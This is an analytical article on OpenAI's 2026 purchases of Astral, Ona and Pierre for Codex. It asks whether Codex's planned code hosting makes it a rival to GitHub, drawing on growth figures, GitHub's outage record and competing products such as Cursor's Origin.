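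OpenAI's statement gives customers some assurance. It specifically told them that they could keep using Code Storage, and closing the service soon afterwards would make developers less likely to trust the next company OpenAI bought. OpenAI has not always kept an acquired service going, although users of Multi, a tool for programmers to work together on screen, knew from the first day that it would close, unlike Pierre's customers. When OpenAI bought Multi in June 2024, Multi gave its users until 24 July before it shut down and deleted their data. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that customers could ask for one more month.

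The statement that customers can continue "while" OpenAI brings the service's features into Codex is ambiguous. The service could continue alongside that work, or only until the work is done. Customers who need certainty could ask Pierre for an order form with, say, six months' notice, a period for copying repositories after the contract ends, and an explicit ban on using their code or usage figures for Codex. Purchase agreements often stop the company being sold from signing unusual contracts before closing, so Pierre may need OpenAI's consent. If OpenAI means to keep serving these customers, it has little reason to refuse the notice period.

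## OpenAI's 2026 purchases for Codex

Pierre is the third company that OpenAI agreed to buy for Codex in 2026. The others were Astral, which makes tools for Python programmers, in March, and Ona, which provides cloud computers for agents to work on, in June. OpenAI may mainly have wanted strong engineering teams, though some commentators see the deals as parts of one plan to take over the whole process of making software.

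### The record from March to November

| | Astral | Ona | Pierre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 19 March 2026 | 11 June 2026 | 4 November 2026 |
| Main products | uv, Ruff and ty, for Python | Cloud environments for developers and agents | Code Storage, Trees, Diffs and Highlights |
| OpenAI's stated purpose | Let Codex take part in the whole development workflow | Let Codex work for hours or days, inside a customer's own cloud | Adapt Git workflows to teams that work with agents |
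| Price | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Closed by early December? | Probably, but the date isn't public | Apparently, since the team now works at OpenAI | Not announced |
| Visible result in Codex | No clear example | An Ona team within Codex, but no clear example of a feature | Trees and Diffs, already there before the deal |

OpenAI said in its statement, *OpenAI to acquire Astral*, that it wanted to "move beyond AI that simply generates code" and have Codex also help plan changes, run tools, check results and maintain software over time. Verdict reported that neither company had disclosed the financial terms.

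It isn't entirely clear whether the Astral deal has closed. In October, Astral's home page still had a banner saying that the company was "to join" OpenAI, though the banner may have been out of date. In the December announcement of ty 1.0, Marsh said that OpenAI had switched to ty "internally", which suggests that he may have been an OpenAI employee by then. The switch made OpenAI's type checking 24 times as fast in the median case and cut peak memory use by 73%, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced a Codex feature based on Astral's work.

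Ona is a German-built company formerly called Gitpod, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI acquires Ona to run Codex agents inside the customer’s own cloud*. It spent years moving software development from laptops to the cloud, and OpenAI credits it with helping 2 million developers. An Ona environment is a cloud machine preloaded with a project's code and tools. It can run in the customer's cloud account, so the customer controls what an agent can access and keeps a log of its actions. Quartz (2026) reported that the price was not public.

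The Ona deal has apparently closed, because the team now works inside OpenAI under its old name. An undated OpenAI job advert, *Product Engineer, Ona*, places the team within Codex and offers $255,000 to $445,000 a year plus equity. The new engineers will work on starting cloud environments, running agents in customers' infrastructure and connecting them to source control and automated testing. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this work has reached users, because OpenAI needn't credit Ona when it adds a feature to Codex.

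OpenAI also made purchases in 2026 that were not for Codex. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was buying Promptfoo, which tests AI systems for security problems, and would add the technology to Frontier, its platform for building "AI coworkers". Willison also lists Crixet, a platform for writing scientific papers, and the hiring of Peter Steinberger, who created the agent OpenClaw. 杨, in *OpenAI收购云环境初创公司Ona，强化AI编程助手Codex竞争力*, adds Torch, a health-care start-up that cost about $60 million. Three purchases for Codex, one of OpenAI's most important products, are a little less striking among so many deals in different fields.

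### One long task

Suppose a hotel chain's booking system runs on an old version of Python. On Friday afternoon, an employee asks Codex to move it to a current version, which takes nine hours and changes 140 files. This example shows what OpenAI could build from the pieces below, though it has not announced a product that combines them all.

The agent first needs a machine to work on. An Ona environment starts in the hotel chain's own cloud account, with the booking system's code already on it. The agent gets a password for a test database, but not for the real one, which holds the guests' names and card details. The employee can then close the laptop and check progress from a phone while the agent works.

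Next, the agent uses uv to install the packages the booking system depends on. uv looks for a set of versions that work with each other and with the new Python. If there isn't one, the agent has to replace a package or change the code that uses it. Ruff detects outdated code, and ty finds type errors that the new package versions cause.

An agent may run these checks after nearly every edit, so their speed matters more than for a person who runs them a few times a day. If an agent runs a one-minute type check 200 times, the checks take three hours and 20 minutes. At 24 times the speed, they take a little over eight minutes. Few projects will match OpenAI's median exactly, but even a much smaller gain would shorten the task noticeably.

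The agent saves its progress as commits on a branch in Code Storage. This partly duplicates Ona, whose persistent environments also keep the files and can keep edits the agent hasn't committed. But other agents and test machines need fixed versions they can fetch, and those belong on a Git server. OpenAI will have to decide how much to save in each place.

On Monday the employee opens the change in the Codex app, where Trees lists the 140 files and Diffs shows how the agent changed them. The employee uses Edit mode to correct a mistake, and the agent reruns the tests in the same environment, which still has everything installed.

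Somebody then has to put the new version live, watch for failed bookings and go back to the old version if necessary. None of the three companies' main products does this, although OpenAI mentioned code going live in its statement about Pierre. The products also don't cover the start of the process, when people decide what to build and track requests. The hotel chain would presumably keep using other companies' services for these jobs.

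The products would fit together well even under separate owners. Codex can use uv, Trees and Diffs under their open-source licences whoever owns them, so OpenAI is mostly paying for the people who make these tools and for control over what those people build next. Ownership matters more for Ona and Code Storage, which are live services with servers and customers.

### Codex's growth

Codex had over 2 million weekly users on 19 March. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Acquire Startup Astral, Expanding Push Into Coding* (2026) reported that the number had tripled since the start of the year, so it must have been around 670,000 in early January. 杨 reports 3 million for April, and on 11 June OpenAI reported more than 5 million.

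These figures imply that the number of users doubled about every seven weeks until mid-March and about every nine weeks from then until June. Percentage growth was slowing slightly, but Codex was adding more people each week than before. OpenAI also said the June figure was up 400% "from earlier this year". That implies a starting point of about 1 million, which is too high for early January, so OpenAI was probably counting from some weeks later.

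The June figure seems to be the latest public one and is almost six months old. It also includes people who aren't programmers. OpenAI wrote in June that people used Codex "to research, analyze, build, and automate their work", and many of them may never look at a diff or need a Git server.

The amount of work done with Codex may matter more for these purchases than the number of users. OpenAI reported in March that usage had grown fivefold since the start of the year while the number of users tripled, so the average user was doing about two thirds more with Codex. It didn't say how it measured usage. OpenAI said that by June the most valuable tasks were taking hours or days rather than minutes. This gives OpenAI a good reason to want better environments and storage. The purchase of Ona can't have caused the growth up to June, because OpenAI had only just agreed to buy the company.

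### Cat Wu's move from Anthropic

On the day of the Pierre announcement, Cat Wu, one of the people behind Claude Code, announced that she was joining OpenAI as head of product management for core products, 界面's *前Claude Code产品负责人宣布加入OpenAI* (2026) reported. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent and a main competitor of Codex. The report appeared at 10:35 on 5 November in Beijing, which was the evening of 4 November in San Francisco.

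Wu had spent two years at Anthropic, where she also worked on Cowork, an agent for general office work. Before that, she was an engineer at YouTube and the data company Scale AI, then a partner at the venture capital firm Index Ventures, where her investments included developer tools, according to 王's *刚刚，Claude Code产品一姐加入OpenAI* (2026). 信報's *Anthropic Claude Code一姐離職 過檔OpenAI* reports that at OpenAI she will work with Thibault Sottiaux, whom OpenAI's Astral statement in March named as the head of Codex.

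吕 treats the two announcements as complementary, with Pierre supplying infrastructure and Wu supplying product experience. That fairly describes what OpenAI gained, but their shared date doesn't show that OpenAI planned them together. Purchases and senior appointments usually take weeks or months to arrange, and Wu's job covers OpenAI's core products, not just Codex.

Besides Wu, the Claude Code engineer Thariq Shihipar also moved. He left Anthropic on 24 October and announced on 26 November that he had joined OpenAI, according to 云头条's *Claude Code 大牛 Thariq 跳槽 OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI can evidently recruit well-known people from its strongest competitor without buying a company.

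### One plan, or three good teams?

吕 argues that the purchases follow a single strategy. Pando handles large numbers of writes, Pierre adds storage and review, and Codex is where people and agents work together. In 吕's view, OpenAI is trying to bring the whole process into one product and so define how people make software with AI.

OpenAI's statements support a modest version of this, namely that the company has had the same broad aim since at least March. That month, Sottiaux wanted Codex to be the agent most capable of "working across the entire software developer lifecycle". The Ona statement in June also referred to work across the software lifecycle, and the Pierre statement in November covered the steps from an agent's first branch to the finished code going live.

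But the aim is so broad that almost any purchase of a developer tool would fit it, including a bug tracker, a testing service or a code editor. The statements therefore don't show that OpenAI had a list of missing parts in March and set out to buy them.

Ona's chief executive, Johannes Landgraf, wrote in June that a sale was "not on my mind" three months earlier, around the time of the Astral announcement. Landgraf decided to sell after talking to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and to the Codex team. OpenAI may have been interested in Ona for longer, but the purchase looks more like a quick response to an opportunity than a step in a detailed plan.

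Competition could also explain the timing. Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise* describes a company-wide meeting at which Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, called Anthropic's recent gains a "wake-up call" and warned against "side quests". A company under such pressure might buy several coding start-ups in a year without first deciding how they would fit together.

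"Own the whole development process" also overstates what OpenAI is getting, because Astral's tools are open source and Ona's environments can run in the customer's cloud. OpenAI would own the software that starts the agents, directs them and shows people the results. This could still be a powerful position, since customers might find Codex hard to replace once all their work passed through it.

One argument that OpenAI bought these companies for their teams is that it could already build similar software quickly. One engineer and a group of Codex agents built Pando, a Git server, in ten weeks. A company that can do that needs people who know what to build more than it needs somebody else's code. The companies' statements also suggest that the teams will work on more than their existing tools. Astral expected its team to "think more broadly about the future of software development" after joining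 Codex, and Deutscher reports that Pierre's team will help OpenAI "ship new products and platforms".

Wu and Shihipar show that OpenAI could have tried to hire the engineers one at a time. But it might not have got all of them, and people who have worked together for years are often worth more as a group. Buying the company also makes it easier for founders to leave, because their investors get paid.

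Of the three purchases, Ona is the hardest to explain as a way to hire engineers. Its customers included large banks and drug companies, and it reported that weekly agent sessions had grown 13-fold since the start of the year. It shared several customers with OpenAI. After the deal closed, OpenAI kept the team together and advertised for more people to do much the same work, which would be odd if it had only wanted the original engineers. The evidence on Astral is more mixed. OpenAI could have used Astral's tools without buying the company, but it has kept the team working on them. It isn't yet clear whether OpenAI is buying Pierre mainly for its staff or its product.

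Most likely, OpenAI wants Codex to cover more of the development process and buys a company when a good team happens to have a useful product. When no purchase is suitable, it builds the product itself, as with Pando. This is a loose strategy, much looser than the one 吕 describes.

Several things could show over the next year whether the plan or the hiring mattered more:

| Evidence | If there was one plan | If OpenAI mainly wanted the teams |
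|---|---|---|
| Codex features | Codex uses the purchased products together by default | The products stay separate or disappear |
| The engineers' work | They connect their products to Codex and to each other | They move to unrelated projects |
| Services sold to outsiders | They continue, or their features reappear in Codex | They close without a replacement |
| The next purchases | They fill gaps, such as putting code live and monitoring it | They follow good teams, even if the products overlap |

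The third row needs care because closing Code Storage wouldn't by itself show that OpenAI had only wanted Pierre's staff. If Codex users could create repositories in the same way a few months later, the product would have survived under another name. Whether OpenAI keeps pyx, Astral's paid package registry, would similarly help show whether it wanted more than Astral's staff. SiliconANGLE (2026) suggested in March that pyx could bring OpenAI new revenue, which would require OpenAI to keep it.

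How OpenAI divided the money would also help show what it wanted. A buyer that mainly wants the staff often puts much of the price into payments that employees receive only if they stay, while a buyer that wants the product has more reason to pay the existing shareholders well. 杨 reports that OpenAI confidentially filed a prospectus with the US securities regulator in June, so public accounts might eventually reveal something about these payments. But companies usually combine small purchases into one total, and all three may be too small for OpenAI to list separately.

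## Whether the deal makes Codex a rival to GitHub

Axios, which broke the news, presented the purchase as a move against GitHub. Deutscher reports that observers saw it as a challenge to GitHub for the age of AI agents. Jornal 24 Horas says OpenAI mainly wants to host more code itself and rely less on GitHub.

OpenAI's statement doesn't mention GitHub or any other competitor. OpenAI wrote that it wanted to "build on the Git workflows that developers already rely on", and many developers follow those workflows on GitHub. 吕 also points out that OpenAI hasn't announced any plan to compete with GitHub directly. This is weak evidence that OpenAI doesn't intend to, because a company waiting for merger approval has good reason not to name a competitor it hopes to beat.

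The case for rivalry has three premises:

1. Codex will store its users' code.
2. Storage is what keeps developers on GitHub.
3. OpenAI has reason to leave GitHub and take its users along.

Codex will probably store some code, and OpenAI has reasons to rely less on GitHub. But people who therefore see Codex as a rival to GitHub greatly overestimate how much storage keeps developers there.

### What Codex might store

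OpenAI's plan to bring Code Storage's features into Codex could mean two different things. One is that Codex would use the storage as a workspace, where agents save their attempts before sending the finished branch to a team's repository on GitHub. Code Storage can already do this, since it synchronises with GitHub without copying ephemeral branches. GitHub would lose some agent traffic, though this might not hurt it at the moment.

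Codex could also keep the authoritative copy of a project's code, which people merge into and release from. It would replace GitHub as a code host only if it did this.

An insurance company with 40 engineers and six years of history on GitHub is unlikely to move the main copy of its code just because Codex offers to keep it. But a florist who asks Codex to build a website for taking orders might have no GitHub account, and would have no reason to open one if Codex saved the project automatically. OpenAI could host many projects like this without taking any customers from GitHub.

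Lovable, one of Pierre's customers, already works this way. At the weekly rate Pierre reports, it creates about 35 million repositories a month on Code Storage. A chart in GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) shows about 24 million new repositories a month across all of GitHub, which has 150 million users according to 新智元. Yet Lovable hasn't displaced GitHub, and most of its repositories are probably experiments that their owners soon abandon. The number of repositories Codex stores would therefore be a poor measure of whether it had become a rival.

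### Why developers stay on GitHub

Pierre's founders initially believed that a serious competitor to GitHub needed its own storage, code review and automated testing. Thornton recalled on Hacker News in February 2026 that storage had felt like a "HUGE moat" for GitHub. Most other companies selling review tools built them on GitHub's API instead of running their own Git servers.

Storage may well have kept competitors out, but it isn't necessarily what keeps users on GitHub. The code itself is easy to move to another host, but the discussions around each change, open bug reports, user permissions and automated tests are much harder to move. Links from other projects will also still point to the old address.

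endler.dev's *GitHub Was Never About the Source Code* makes a similar argument about the community. The writer, who was prompted by yet another outage, describes GitHub as a place to spend time with friends. This applies better to open-source developers than to a bank whose repositories are all private. The bank probably stays because its permissions, tests and audit procedures are set up around GitHub.

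Thornton drew the same distinction in February. "GitHub is a social consumer coding product first," he wrote, with user accounts, reviews, discussions and automated tests, whereas Code Storage is only infrastructure. He had a commercial reason to play down any rivalry, because many of Pierre's potential customers also used GitHub, but his description fits the product. The table lists what Pierre and Codex could each contribute to a full code host.

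| Part of a code host | Pierre | Codex when OpenAI announced the deal | What neither supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Code Storage | Working copies of repositories | Little |
| Accounts and permissions | Tokens for programs, but no accounts for a customer's users | OpenAI accounts | Rules for which people may read, change or merge each repository |
| Review | Trees and Diffs, for building review screens | A screen for reading changes, and an agent that reviews them | A pull request system of its own |
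| Issues (bug reports and requests) | None | An agent that can work on them | A shared list where a team tracks them |
| Automated tests | Messages that can start tests elsewhere | Tests that an agent runs during its task | A service that tests every change, whoever made it |
| Public network of projects | None | None | Public profiles, and a place to find and contribute to other people's projects |

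OpenAI could fill most of these gaps itself. Permissions and issue lists are ordinary software, and the cloud environments OpenAI acquired with Ona could run the tests. A Hacker News commenter said that a Git service for agents would eventually need automated tests, pull requests, release management and public repositories, and that its owner would then have "just copied GitHub".

The public network is different because it depends on other people using it. Even Anthropic, which replaced Git for its own monorepo, keeps Claude Code's public repository on GitHub, according to 听雨. OpenAI publishes its open-source code there too. If Codex becomes a code host, it will probably compete first for new projects and private company code, where the network matters least.

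### GitHub's outages

According to 听雨, the technology news site The Information reported in March 2026 that GitHub outages had repeatedly interrupted OpenAI's engineers and that OpenAI was building an internal alternative. This was presumably Pando, which began carrying production traffic the following month, about half a year before OpenAI agreed to buy Pierre. Since OpenAI already had its own replacement by then, its engineers' trouble with GitHub explains Pando much better than it explains the purchase.

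Codex's customers still depend on GitHub, however, and August was a bad month for them. GitHub (2026) lists five incidents in its availability report:

| Date | Duration | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August | 10 hours 42 minutes | GitHub Actions, which runs automated tests and builds |
| 17 August | 7 hours 35 minutes | Sign-in, pull requests, issues, APIs, Actions and GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot |
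| 20 August | 9 hours 54 minutes | Status updates for Copilot's cloud agent |
| 26 August | 2 hours 50 minutes | GitHub Actions |
| 27 August | 2 hours 8 minutes | Requests to one of Copilot's AI models, Kimi K3 |

The failure on 6 August began with a routine update to Actions. Installing the update briefly took some capacity out of service at one site, though nothing was wrong with the new code. The traffic moved to other sites that were already close to their limits, which also became overloaded. Machines then kept receiving jobs that were no longer valid because of a separate bug, and this slowed the recovery.

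On 17 August traffic reached a new peak, and part of a data centre in the central United States failed to scale up with it. People and programs couldn't sign in, which disrupted many other services. Some software retried its failed requests, which added to the load.

Accounts differ on how long this outage lasted. GitHub (2026) counts 7 hours and 47 minutes in its incident note, which uses an earlier start time than the monthly report. Bishop (2026), in *GitHub outage disrupts developers worldwide in latest setback for Microsoft coding platform*, reported just over three hours, which is about how long most services took to recover. At the outage's worst point, about 20% of requests to the website and APIs failed, along with about half of archive and individual file downloads.

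Copying GitHub's storage wouldn't have prevented either of the two big August failures. One was in automated testing and the other started with user sign-in, and Code Storage offers neither service. An agent platform that keeps its repositories with Pierre could have continued saving work on 17 August. But if OpenAI added all the missing services to Codex, it would also have to keep them running during sudden peaks in demand.

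It is less clear that GitHub became steadily worse during the year. GitHub (2026) counted two incidents in January, six in February, four in March and ten in April. Later reports list eight for July, five for August and two for September, and *GitHub availability report* (Oleksy, 2026) lists eight for October. These eight months average 5.6 incidents, compared with four a month in the last quarter of 2025. The counts are a crude measure, because a fault in one AI model counts as much as an outage of the whole site.

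GitHub's trouble continued in November, 听雨 reports, with two incidents on the 3rd, one of which affected Git operations, and failed or delayed pull requests on the 4th. Axios published its story about Pierre on the 4th too. The timing was a coincidence, since acquisitions take longer than a day to negotiate, but it probably made a story about a GitHub rival more appealing.

OpenAI also has a commercial reason to want Code Storage, which seems more lasting than GitHub's outages. 新智元 argues that programmers can switch between companies' models with a click, but will find it hard to leave once their repositories, reviews and history are all in one company's tool. But hosting users' reviews and permissions would give OpenAI a stronger hold on them than storing their files.

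### How Codex uses GitHub today

A Codex user can connect a GitHub account and choose a repository. Codex copies it to a cloud machine, makes changes there and can propose them as a pull request on GitHub. It can also review pull requests written by people or other agents. GitHub keeps the official copy of the code and controls who can merge changes into it.

OpenAI's *Elevated error rates for most hosted Code Reviews and Security Reviews* (2026), a notice from 27 October, shows how closely Codex and GitHub are connected, since the affected reviews run on private GitHub repositories. OpenAI was still investigating and had not named a cause, so the fault may have been OpenAI's rather than GitHub's.

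According to outages.live's *OpenAI* (2026), Codex had trouble reviewing and merging pull requests on 25 November, three weeks after OpenAI announced the Pierre deal. OpenAI attributed the failures to a disruption at GitHub. Codex customers can therefore lose part of a service they pay for because of a fault at GitHub, which sells a competing agent. That gives OpenAI a good reason to offer an alternative to GitHub, though most teams would benefit only if they moved their pull requests as well as their files.

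### Microsoft's two interests

Microsoft bought GitHub in 2018 for $7.5 billion and later became one of OpenAI's largest investors. It held about 27% of OpenAI after its restructuring in October 2025. That share has probably fallen, because OpenAI has raised more money since then.

This stake gives Microsoft a reason to want Codex to succeed, but not at GitHub's expense. If Codex took a dollar of profit from GitHub, Microsoft would lose the whole dollar and recover at most about 27 cents through its shares in OpenAI. Microsoft does best when Codex finds new customers who keep their code on GitHub. The two companies were competing in coding tools well before this deal, through Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's Codex. 吕 expects the competition to spread from these tools to the infrastructure beneath them.

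Microsoft could retaliate by restricting Codex's access to GitHub. Pierre's customers had worried about a similar restriction when Pierre was selling them a way to avoid it. A gradual change, such as higher prices or tighter limits for heavy API users, is more plausible than a block, and GitHub could justify it by the load that agents create. A block would anger the many companies that pay for GitHub and also use Codex, just when GitHub's outages have given them a reason to look elsewhere. It would also reduce the value of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI.

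Microsoft reportedly turned to Amazon, its biggest rival in cloud computing, when demand from AI overwhelmed GitHub (Okemwa, 2026, *AI‑driven GitHub outages pushed Microsoft into an unexpected alliance with Amazon*). OpenAI and GitHub could likewise compete for new projects while serving the same customers.

### Other companies entering the market

Cursor is further along than OpenAI. Its code host, Origin, opened for early testing on 17 August, three days after Elon Musk's company SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor. GitHub's long outage happened to be the same day, and Matt Palmer, a Cursor employee, joked that they had meant to launch earlier but GitHub was down again.

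听雨 describes two ways to use Origin. A team can host a new project entirely on Origin, reviewing changes and merging branches there without GitHub. An existing project can stay on GitHub while Cursor keeps a synchronised copy. Comments written in Cursor then also appear on GitHub, and GitHub's version remains authoritative.

The synchronised copy is the more interesting threat to GitHub. Team members can review everything in Cursor, so they can stop opening GitHub's website without the team deciding to leave, moving any issues or changing its tests. GitHub would still store the code and run the tests, which cost it money, while people spent their day in Cursor. Eventually, the team might see little reason to keep paying for both. OpenAI could do the same with Codex, whose app already has Trees and Diffs for reading changes.

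Entire, a startup from former GitHub chief executive Thomas Dohmke, is a more direct rival to GitHub than Pierre is. Kelly (2026), in *Former GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke’s startup just unveiled a GitHub alternative*, reported on 26 October that Entire's new platform has GitHub's staple features and adds others for working with agents. But Entire has to persuade teams to move to a new company, while OpenAI and Cursor can offer hosting to people who already use their agents every day.

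Cloudflare, which runs a worldwide network of servers for other companies' websites and applications, offers a Git-compatible storage service called Artifacts. Programs can create and use the storage themselves, so the closest competitor to Artifacts is Code Storage. A platform like Lovable might consider replacing Pierre with Artifacts, but the service wouldn't suit a team looking for somewhere to discuss bugs.

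Meta's purchase of Conductor became public on the same day as OpenAI's deal. 新智元 reports that more than 100,000 programmers use Conductor, including some at Spotify and Notion. Conductor lets them run several Claude Code or Codex agents side by side, each in its own workspace, and invite colleagues to watch, review the changes and merge them. Conductor's whole team is joining Meta's AI laboratory, where it will work with Nat Friedman, who ran GitHub after Microsoft bought it.

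| Product | What it offers | Main users | Competes most directly with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin (Cursor) | Repositories, review and merging | Developers who already use Cursor | GitHub |
| Entire's platform | GitHub's staple features, adapted to agents | Software teams | GitHub |
| Artifacts (Cloudflare) | Git storage through an API | Companies building applications and agents | Code Storage |
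| Conductor (Meta) | A place to direct several agents and review their work | Programmers who use other companies' agents | The Codex app |
| Code Storage (Pierre) | Git storage through an API | Companies building applications and agents | Artifacts |

Meta now owns Conductor, an app that people use to run OpenAI's agent, though it doesn't host code. If people chose their agents, reviewed the results and merged the code there, OpenAI could easily lose them, since they could switch to Claude Code without changing anything else. Meta may use the team for something different, as it is hiring all of them to work on new interfaces. Still, the purchase suggests that the large AI companies value the place where people direct and check agents at least as much as the place where the code is stored.

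### GitHub's response

GitHub doesn't appear to have commented on the Pierre deal, but it has responded publicly to its outages. After the August failures, its chief technology officer, Vladimir Fedorov, wrote in GitHub's account that both major incidents happened because the company failed to add capacity in time to meet demand. The remedies he listed include new hardware, limits on how often software may repeat failed requests, and work to stop a fault in one system from spreading to others.

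GitHub is also moving from its own data centres to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Azure handled 12% of GitHub's load in May and about 58% by the time Fedorov wrote, including half of all Git operations. That is fast for a service that has to stay online during the move. But in June, Okemwa doubted that Microsoft would meet its plan to have GitHub entirely on Azure by 2027.

In its August report, GitHub listed its priorities as "availability, then capacity, then features". This is sensible after such a month, but it gives Cursor, Entire and OpenAI time to add features for agents while many of GitHub's engineers are busy with repairs. But GitHub still plans to expand what it offers. At its annual conference in October, it set out a plan to be "the most comprehensive, end-to-end software delivery system in the world". OpenAI wants something very similar for Codex, so the two companies' ambitions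 overlap much more than their current products do.

GitHub's new storage system, Rubicon, is due to reach more customers in early 2027. If Jornal 24 Horas is right about the date, OpenAI will start adding Code Storage to Codex that year. By then, companies considering leaving GitHub because of its outages may have less reason to go, and OpenAI would have to win them over with a better way to review and merge the code their agents write.
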